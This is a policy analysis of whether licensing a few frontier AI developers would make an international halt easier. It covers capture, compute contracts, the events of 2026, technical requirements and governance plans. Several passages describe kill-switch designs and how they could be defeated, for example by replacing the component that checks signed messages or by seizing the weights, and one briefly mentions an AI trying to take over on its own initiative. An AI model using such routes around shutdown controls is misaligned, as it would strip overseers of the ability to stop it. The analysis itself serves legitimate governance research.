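The paper gives good reason to expect that developers would cut fewer corners before a halt if there were fewer of them. It provides much less evidence that they would agree to one, because the teams it models race only once and cannot stop, inspect each other or make a deal.

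### Why licence holders might resist a halt

Three developers could agree to a halt more easily than ten could, but they could also organise against one more easily. A company with a third of an industry gets about a third of whatever its lobbying wins, while one of ten equal companies gets a tenth, so the larger company has more reason to pay for lobbying. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument about small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Licences reserved for a few developers would also bring them profits that competitors could not erode, and a long halt would threaten those profits.

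AI companies already help write their own rules. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October 2026, and that one of its main lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal law should override state law. The economist Alex Tabarrok is more hopeful in the same article. He thinks companies capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas AI regulation is being argued in public, and he expects business to lose influence as voters pay more attention. That may hold for a first licensing law, but probably less so for the routine decisions of a licensing office ten years later.

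Licence holders would also keep the means to resume work. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers. At least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. During a halt, a company like that would have the staff and hardware to restart almost at once, so inspectors would have less time to catch a restart than if nobody had done top-tier work for years.

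Governments might resist too. If a country had only one or two licensed developers, its leaders would probably see them as national assets. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would own 52% of the project, so its government would lose money if work stopped. At the United Nations in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute. That week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI, but the United States and China have almost all the frontier developers. If those two governments agreed to a halt, they could order their own companies to stop, so only the two governments would need reassurance, however many companies they had.

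### Contracts that a company cannot cancel

A developer that stops work may still have to pay for its computers. Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing and reported on 29 September that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners (carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

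| Partner | Amount | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Largely not |
| Google | $111.1 billion | No, it must pay the difference if it uses less |
| Amazon | $110 billion | No, on similar terms |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaks the contract |
| AMD | Over $20 billion | Not reported |

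The amounts total about $518 billion, and the four that Anthropic mostly cannot cancel total $413.7 billion, or 80%. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), also based on Reuters' reporting, says the company planned to spend all $518 billion in the coming year. That must be a mistake, since the Amazon contract alone runs until 2036 and Anthropic spent only $7.33 billion on computing in 2025.

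Later figures count different things. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the total in the public prospectus it filed on 26 October, and warns against mixing Reuters' number with MarketWatch's later estimate of up to $807 billion in potential spending. *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026), which summarises a Fortune report, adds capacity reserved for 2028–2031 to $417 billion in agreements and gives a total of $542–567 billion. *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* (Yeni Şafak) describes the $417 billion as payable regardless of business conditions. The fixed part is therefore a little over $400 billion on either basis.

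If Anthropic paid $414 billion evenly over seven to ten years, it would owe $41–59 billion a year. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so a halt that halved its sales would put it in serious financial trouble. An opinion article in Common Dreams argues that such computing contracts create a powerful incentive against any pause, and that millions of households with Anthropic shares in their pension funds would also oppose one. It proposes a federal licence that lets the authority pause training or deployment whatever a computing contract says.

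The contracts are a weaker obstacle to a halt in training than these totals suggest. The company could still sell its existing models, and it could move some of its research chips to serve paying customers, who it told investors wanted more computing power than it had. More than 80% of Anthropic's recent quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so a company that stopped alone could lose most of its customers to rivals within a year. If everyone stopped, no newer model would draw those customers away. The contracts therefore make a halt very expensive for a company that stops alone, but much less so if all developers stop together.

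Google complicates any agreement to halt because it both supplies Anthropic and competes with it. If Anthropic paused alone, it would keep paying Google for computers while Google trained better models. A law that overrode these contracts would shift the loss to suppliers such as Google and Amazon, which would be well placed to lobby against it.

Shareholders may object less than Common Dreams expects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a company controlled by its co-founders 50.1% of the ordinary votes, so outside investors could not vote down a pause. UA.News reports that the shares rose 16% on 30 November, the day Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training its next model. Investors did not panic, though an analyst's recommendation and the shares' inclusion in a stock index that day may explain the rise.

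### What happened when developers tried in 2026

Few companies were at the frontier in 2026, and several of their leaders said publicly that they wanted to slow down. The year is therefore a fair test of whether having few developers is enough for them to agree a halt, though it doesn't test licensing, because no developer held a licence to train.

In July, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). On 12 September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis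 agreed the same day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the exception. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already held back a model on its own.

The agreement in principle came quickly, as the case for small numbers would predict, and legal trouble followed almost as quickly. On 18 September, Huamani reports, four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to give customers slower progress. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Antitrust law is a problem here because, in the repeated-game model, a halt agreed among competitors has the same structure as a cartel, whatever its purpose. Amodei had anticipated this and wanted the government to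 mediate the companies' discussions "or at least enable" them. A licensing authority would solve the problem more cleanly, since it could suspend every licence by order, without any agreement among the companies.

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, six companies signed the White House accord, which did not require anyone to pause. A small group had again agreed quickly, this time on terms that placed little burden on its members.

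The developers' behaviour was less consistent. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 within two weeks of the essay, and The Korea Times describes the release as an answer to OpenAI's momentum. Although Hassabis had supported Amodei, Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post. OpenAI did stop much of its training for a time, but in response to its own failures rather than under a joint agreement, and its competitors did not stop.

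Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training its next model became public on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He said no incident had caused the delay and that it could last beyond January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work, and that smaller research projects continued. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

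Those leads fit MacAskill's argument on a small scale. A company can pause alone for a few weeks and remain competitive, but a year-long halt would exceed nearly any lead Amodei describes. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down further only if the whole industry does.

Amodei now wants a law instead of an agreement because, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he thinks a single company that did not comply could endanger the public. His law would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute, and would have a qualified agency set the thresholds. His proposal does not require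 a small number of developers, because a law would bind all of them.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman also proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, but they did not explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. Two days later, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported that there were still no new laws or real enforcement. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could absorb its costs and small ones could not. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disagrees with the call to slow down, according to UA.News. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if others trained fewer models.

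Licence holders and their employees might not be united in defending their work. Ya Libnan reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. If licensing only a few developers brought most of the world's frontier researchers into those organisations, the researchers could force a halt by refusing to continue more easily than they could in an open industry, where a rival might hire replacements or carry on.

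The year's events suggest that a small group can quickly agree that slowing down would be good, and that individual members will pause for a few weeks for their own reasons. They include no example of competitors stopping together. A licensing law could have removed the antitrust risk and bound Google and Meta along with the others. But it would not have settled what to do about Chinese developers, a problem Amodei gives as a reason for rejecting a full stop.

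### The technical requirements for a halt

Governments also need the means to carry out a halt. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures in six groups and grade how ready each one is. They grade 15 high (no technological hurdles remain), 12 medium (significant work is needed) and 8 low (there is no working prototype). They call these grades preliminary. All three work for MIRI, which wants governments to be able to halt AI.

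The paper does not consider how many developers a government has licensed. The last column below is this report's judgment of how that number would matter, based on the work inspectors would have to do.

| Group | Ready now | Not ready | Would fewer licence holders help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Chips that verify their own location | Little, since inspectors must find everybody's chips |
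| Controlling chip factories | Spotting new factories, shutting existing ones | Checking that new chips contain the required controls | No |
| Monitoring computation | Setting compute thresholds, controls at data centres | Controls in chips or software, limits on consumer hardware | At declared sites |
| Monitoring developers | Reports, outside tests, whistleblowers, espionage | Automated auditors | Yes |
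| Preventing the spread of models | Restricted access, limits on publishing weights | Models that run only on particular hardware or resist modification | Yes, with fewer sets of weights to guard |
| Controlling research | Tracking key researchers, instructing models not to help with algorithms | None graded low | Partly |

Having fewer licence holders makes it easier to audit companies and protect model weights, but does little about smuggled chips, new factories or a small team with a better algorithm. It could make research either easier or harder to monitor. Inspectors would have fewer laboratories to visit, but more skilled people would be working outside them, and governments would have to know where those people went.

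Barnett and colleagues find that every plan they examine needs substantial control over chips, and that most depend on at least some measures graded low. One of their plans avoids much of this work by having governments stop production of advanced AI chips, which are made in a few dozen factories that are costly, fragile and hard to hide. Rival states could check from outside that the factories had closed, without reading code or auditing laboratories. Barnett and colleagues think that if governments acted early enough, this might delay dangerous AI by decades, perhaps without any control over existing chips.

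Such a moratorium would depend only on the number of chip makers, which is already small, and not on the number of AI developers. It would harm many more people than a halt in frontier training, including researchers and businesses with no interest in the top tier. It would also work slowly, because installed chips could go on training models. A halt aimed at licensed developers could take effect within a day, so governments worried about a particular model would still need that kind of halt.

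## The power of the licence holders and the checks proposed on it

A law that keeps nearly everyone below a capability threshold also leaves them weaker than the few licensed to exceed it. Suppose a licence holder has a model as good as a skilled engineer, military planner or hacker, and enough chips to run a million copies. A state that controlled the model could develop weapons faster than its rivals, charge other countries whatever it liked for access, read its own citizens' messages, write propaganda and direct drones. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), a working paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, warns that automating intelligence analysis, policing and military work could make coups easier. Coup plotters today need the cooperation of many officers and officials, any of whom may refuse.

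An open race could concentrate power too. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal for tight international control, argues that competing states would take people out of important decisions because human judgement slows AI down. A government funded by AI revenue would also depend less on its citizens' taxes and labour, as some oil-rich governments already do. The objection that a reserved licence concentrates power therefore counts against it only if the licence would do so more than a race would. That depends partly on whether the power would go to the state that hosts the project, the project's managers or the licensed companies.

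### A host state that seizes the data centres

MacAskill's plan for Forethought has the most safeguards against one country taking over. A takeover could begin after the project finishes a model that can do AI research unaided, if the American president declared an emergency and sent troops into the data centres on US soil. Under the draft treaty, those data centres hold half the project's computing power.

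The supermajority rule could not stop the troops, but it might have helped earlier. The draft treaty makes limits on the model's behaviour a major decision, and suggests one that keeps the model from being loyal to any one country or person. A model trained that way might refuse to help whoever had seized it, but a government that had the weights could retrain it.

MacAskill does not say how many leaders would have to act together to use the kill switches. Bostrom describes an arrangement that would settle this. Each of *M* countries has a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running as long as at least *N* messages arrive. If any *H* countries should be able to stop the computers by staying silent, then

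*N* = *M* − *H* + 1

With nine founders and *H* = 6, the computers need messages from four founders to keep running. The United States and any three allies could provide these, and no group smaller than six could stop the computers. Troops who cut the cables would shut the computers down, whereas if the switch worked by sending a "stop" signal, cutting the cables would prevent a shutdown.

If the messages are due once a month, the seized computers could run for up to a month, but if they are due every hour, a network fault could stop the whole project. Engineers who control the building could also replace the part that checks the messages. That might take hours if the check is ordinary software, and months if chip makers have built it into every chip.

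By then the troops would probably have the weights, because dividing the decryption key among the founders does not protect the copy in use on the chips. American cloud companies have plenty of other chips to run it on.

The allies would still have their half of the data centres and could stop selling chip-making equipment. Ending those sales would hurt a government that needed better chips, but less so if the new model soon helped American companies make their own equipment. The safeguards would probably work best as a deterrent before the project finished the model, and afterwards they might delay the United States by only a few weeks.

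### An organisation that its members cannot control

A shared project could also become too powerful for any of its members to control. Its managers would run the most capable AI in the world, know more about it than any national inspector, and supply services that governments relied on. MSADS would leave states the means to stop the organisation they create. It builds on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance.

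Under MSADS, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would gather most frontier computing power in a few monitored sites, starting with existing data centres. Only facilities it supervised could do AI research above a compute threshold, so the scheme is a licensed monopoly. The IOCCR could use its most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and building defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. At first its structure would copy that of the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) of the 1950s, which had a strong executive that a parliament could dismiss and a council of governments could restrain.

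If a member broke the rules, the IOCCR could cut off its access to the best models and, in grave cases, reduce its general computing power. If the IOCCR itself misbehaved, states would have these options:

- A large enough minority of members could vote to pause AI development against its wishes.
- About 30% of members, or perhaps a larger share, could switch off computers remotely.
- Any state with suitable weapons could attack the data centres, which would be far from cities.

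If the IOCCR's executive ignored a vote to pause because it thought its next model would solve the safety problem, 30% of members could switch off the computers. That would be 58 countries if all 193 UN members had joined and each counted equally. This is a realistic number, but it invites abuse. The 58 smallest UN members have less than 1% of the world's people, and they could threaten a shutdown to get more computing power for themselves. If the 30% referred to population instead, India and China could switch off the computers without anyone else.

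Using the switch to shut everything down could also disrupt hospitals and banks, because the IOCCR would supply most of the world's advanced AI, and members might hesitate until it was too late. They would need a switch that could stop one training run and leave ordinary services on. They would also need to be sure it still worked, since the organisation they wanted to restrain would be maintaining the machines.

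The last option is missiles, which only a few states could use against a distant and well-defended site. Most members would have to rely on a power such as France or China. The rule about remote sites would also take years to have any effect, because some of the largest existing data centres are near cities, including xAI's in Memphis. A French strike on an American site would be an attack on the United States, whichever organisation ran the computers. The plan's author replies that Ukraine hits targets inside Russia without provoking nuclear retaliation, and that the United States would fear a French counterattack. The comparison with Ukraine is weak because Ukraine was already at war with Russia and has no nuclear weapons.

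The author wants France, Britain and other European states to press for this system by warning, in deliberately vague terms, that they might intervene against AI projects outside it. The precedent for quick agreement is the ECSC, which went from a public proposal in May 1950 to working institutions by August 1952. But the ECSC had six members, and the IOCCR would need the United States and China. The author is unsure whether the whole approach would do more good than harm. That doubt is reasonable, because the plan relies partly on threats of attack to reduce the risk of war.

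### Licensed companies that capture their regulator

Companies have captured a regulator when it serves their interests instead of the public's. One traditional check is to have separate bodies license an industry and promote it. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission did both for civilian nuclear power. Officials who wanted the industry to grow had a reason to overlook weaknesses in applications, and in 1974 Congress gave the licensing to a new body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

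Under MacAskill's plan, the project that develops AI would also approve or refuse its competitors' training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States would hold 52% of the votes on these requests and receive 52% of the project's profits, which a new competitor might reduce.

Suppose a country has three licensed companies, and one company's model narrowly fails a containment test. The economy ministry wants the model released, but it cannot give the licensing office orders because the legislature has separated the two. The company then argues that its engineers have a better statistical method, under which the model passes. Most of the office's specialists used to work for one of the three companies and may want to again, and few people elsewhere know enough to judge the method. Separating the office from the ministry does not solve these problems, and reserving licences for a few companies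 makes them worse because AI engineers have fewer other places to work.

American aviation shows the same limit. In 1996 Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mission. The agency still relied on Boeing's employees for much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Bostrom notes that American defence contractors have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts, and he expects that AI companies might try similar tactics. They would have the money, since one percent of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about $670 million a year, roughly two thirds of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's total spending. A licensing law could provide good pay for the regulator's specialists and bar them from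 working for a licence holder for some years after they leave. It could also have foreign experts review disputed decisions, though experts from a country without a licence holder might have their own reasons to refuse.

### Open Global Investment

Bostrom proposes instead to leave AI with private companies and let people and governments all over the world own them. He calls this Open Global Investment (OGI) and regards the present industry as an imperfect version of it. One variant has several competing companies and the other has only one. The United States could bring about the second variant by banning unlicensed AGI projects and licensing only one company. OGI is therefore compatible with a licensed monopoly, but differs from the other plans in who would own it.

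Foreign governments could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom hopes rivals with a stake in the company would feel less need to race against it. Rich and powerful people in many countries, including the United States, would lose money if the US government seized it. The company would rely on property law. Bostrom thinks this arrangement may be more dependable than a new treaty organisation and would certainly be quicker to set up.

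He also argues that OGI would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. An American project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans shared equally in it, and world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. Both distributions are extremely unequal. The comparison omits an international project such as MacAskill's, which would give some equity to countries that paid nothing.

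Votes could be even more concentrated than ownership. In an illustration, Bostrom gives class A shares one vote each, class B ten and class C a thousand, with class C perhaps going to founders. If 90% of a company's shares were class A, 9% class B and 1% class C, the class C holders would have 1,000 of every 1,180 votes, or 85%, even if the public worldwide owned the other 99% of the shares.

If the United States nationalised the company, foreign shareholders could sue, because the Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation when the government takes property. Bostrom concedes that this protection has failed before, and that emergency laws have allowed the government to freeze foreigners' assets. Even if the shareholders won, they would get money but lose their influence over the AI, and a foreign government may have bought the shares for that influence.

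Bostrom thinks OGI has an advantage over a government project because dangerous work could go ahead only if both the company and the government allowed it. That advantage would be lost if the company captured its regulator or the government took over the company, because one party would then control both decisions.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom acknowledged that OGI does not particularly address an AI that tries to take over the world on its own initiative, and said that every governance model shares this problem. A MIRI researcher disagreed, saying that a halt would prevent anyone from building such an AI. The researcher cited *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares four futures: a US national project, light regulation much like today's, countries deterring each other with threats of sabotage, and an off switch followed by a halt. It finds an unacceptable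 risk of catastrophe in all but the last, a conclusion MIRI repeated in April 2026. MIRI would presumably reject OGI with several companies, which is close to the present system, and have similar doubts about the threats in MSADS.

The researcher is right that spreading ownership does not make a model easier to control. Bostrom's defence is that the paper compares ways of developing AGI and leaves open whether anyone should. A government could also halt development until companies met its safety standards, but OGI might make that harder, because Bostrom suggests protecting foreign investors by treaty and investors can use such treaties to challenge regulation. In 2011 Philip Morris brought a claim against Australia over plain cigarette packaging. It lost in 2015, but only because the arbitrators found that it had reorganised itself to gain the treaty's protection. Shareholders in a halted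 AI company might have a stronger case.

A halt would also concentrate power. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would decide how other countries could use their chips. This power would be less dangerous than control of a superintelligence, but countries with no vote would have reason to resent it.

### What excluded countries would receive

The plans offer very different things to countries outside the leading group:

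| Plan | What such a country could get | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Membership, useful results and an unspecified share of profits | Large training runs |
| MacAskill | A share of 10% of the equity, cheap but restricted access to models, trade in AI products, promises about sovereignty and resources | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission |
| MSADS | Shared technology, and computing quotas that take account of population and need | At first, control of most advanced computing power |
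| Scher and colleagues | Protection from superintelligence, and continued use of existing models | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and much AI research |
| Bostrom | The right to buy shares | Nothing, unless governments add other rules |

If MacAskill's project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and about 190 countries were in good standing, Nigeria would own roughly 0.17% of the project and get $1.7 billion, or about $7 per person, despite having about 2.8% of the world's people. Tuvalu, with only about 10,000 people, would get $263 million from its equal share alone, or about $26,000 per person. The United States, having paid 52% of the cost, would get about $1,500 per person. MacAskill could make the division fairer by basing the part shared among all eligible countries entirely on population, but small countries would lose nearly everything and Nigerians would still get only about $12 each.

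Under OGI, Nigeria would have to pay about $1.7 billion for the same 0.17% of a company worth $1 trillion. Bostrom accepts that poor countries would have little influence, but thinks they would have even less under an American government project or a privately held company. He suggests that charities and sovereign wealth funds could buy shares on behalf of people who cannot afford them.

Access to models may matter more than dividends. A hospital system or tax office that relied on the project's AI would be in trouble if the project withdrew it, as the US government did for foreign users of Mythos and Fable in June 2026. Votes would give outsiders some protection. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a more inclusive body, with support from the United Nations, governments and companies and some form of democratic accountability. It still lists centralised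 power and fair representation among its ten main challenges. Bostrom doubts that a body with staff from nearly 200 countries could work quickly or keep secrets.

### Whether anyone could enforce a promise to share

The United States has broken a promise of this kind before. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would continue to cooperate on atomic energy after the war until both decided to stop. Congress ended the cooperation in 1946 by passing the McMahon Act, though most members did not know about the agreement. Britain then tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Americans resumed full cooperation in 1958, when Britain had much more to offer. A country that had agreed not to train frontier models could not regain its influence this way without breaking the agreement.

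A formal treaty would be somewhat stronger, but Bostrom explains that American courts apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty. He gives the example of the Sioux, whose 1868 treaty guaranteed them the Black Hills of South Dakota. The army took the land in 1876–77 after settlers found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million in compensation, which they have refused because they want the land.

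Without a court that can compel it, a project has a financial reason to keep its promise only while breaking it would cost more. Suppose the project owes outsiders a share *s* of its yearly profit *G*, and they could cost it *L* a year by closing their markets or refusing supplies. The promise is safe if

*sG* ≤ *L*

With *s* at 10%, *G* at $1 trillion and *L* at $200 billion, the project would save $100 billion by cheating and lose $200 billion. If its profit grew to $10 trillion and *L* stayed the same, it would save $1 trillion by cheating and still lose only $200 billion. *L* would probably grow too if most of the profit came from foreign customers, but it might not if the profit came from AI working inside the leading country. Superior weapons would also make retaliation riskier.

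Countries outside the project could ask for benefits that it could not easily take back. The project could give them medicines and scientific results as soon as it had them, or pay part of its profits each year into a fund held in a neutral country. It could also put data centres on their territory, though MacAskill reserves these for the founders and the chips would be out of date within a few years. Most of these benefits would arrive only after the project had succeeded, but the countries would have to give up their own frontier training at the start.
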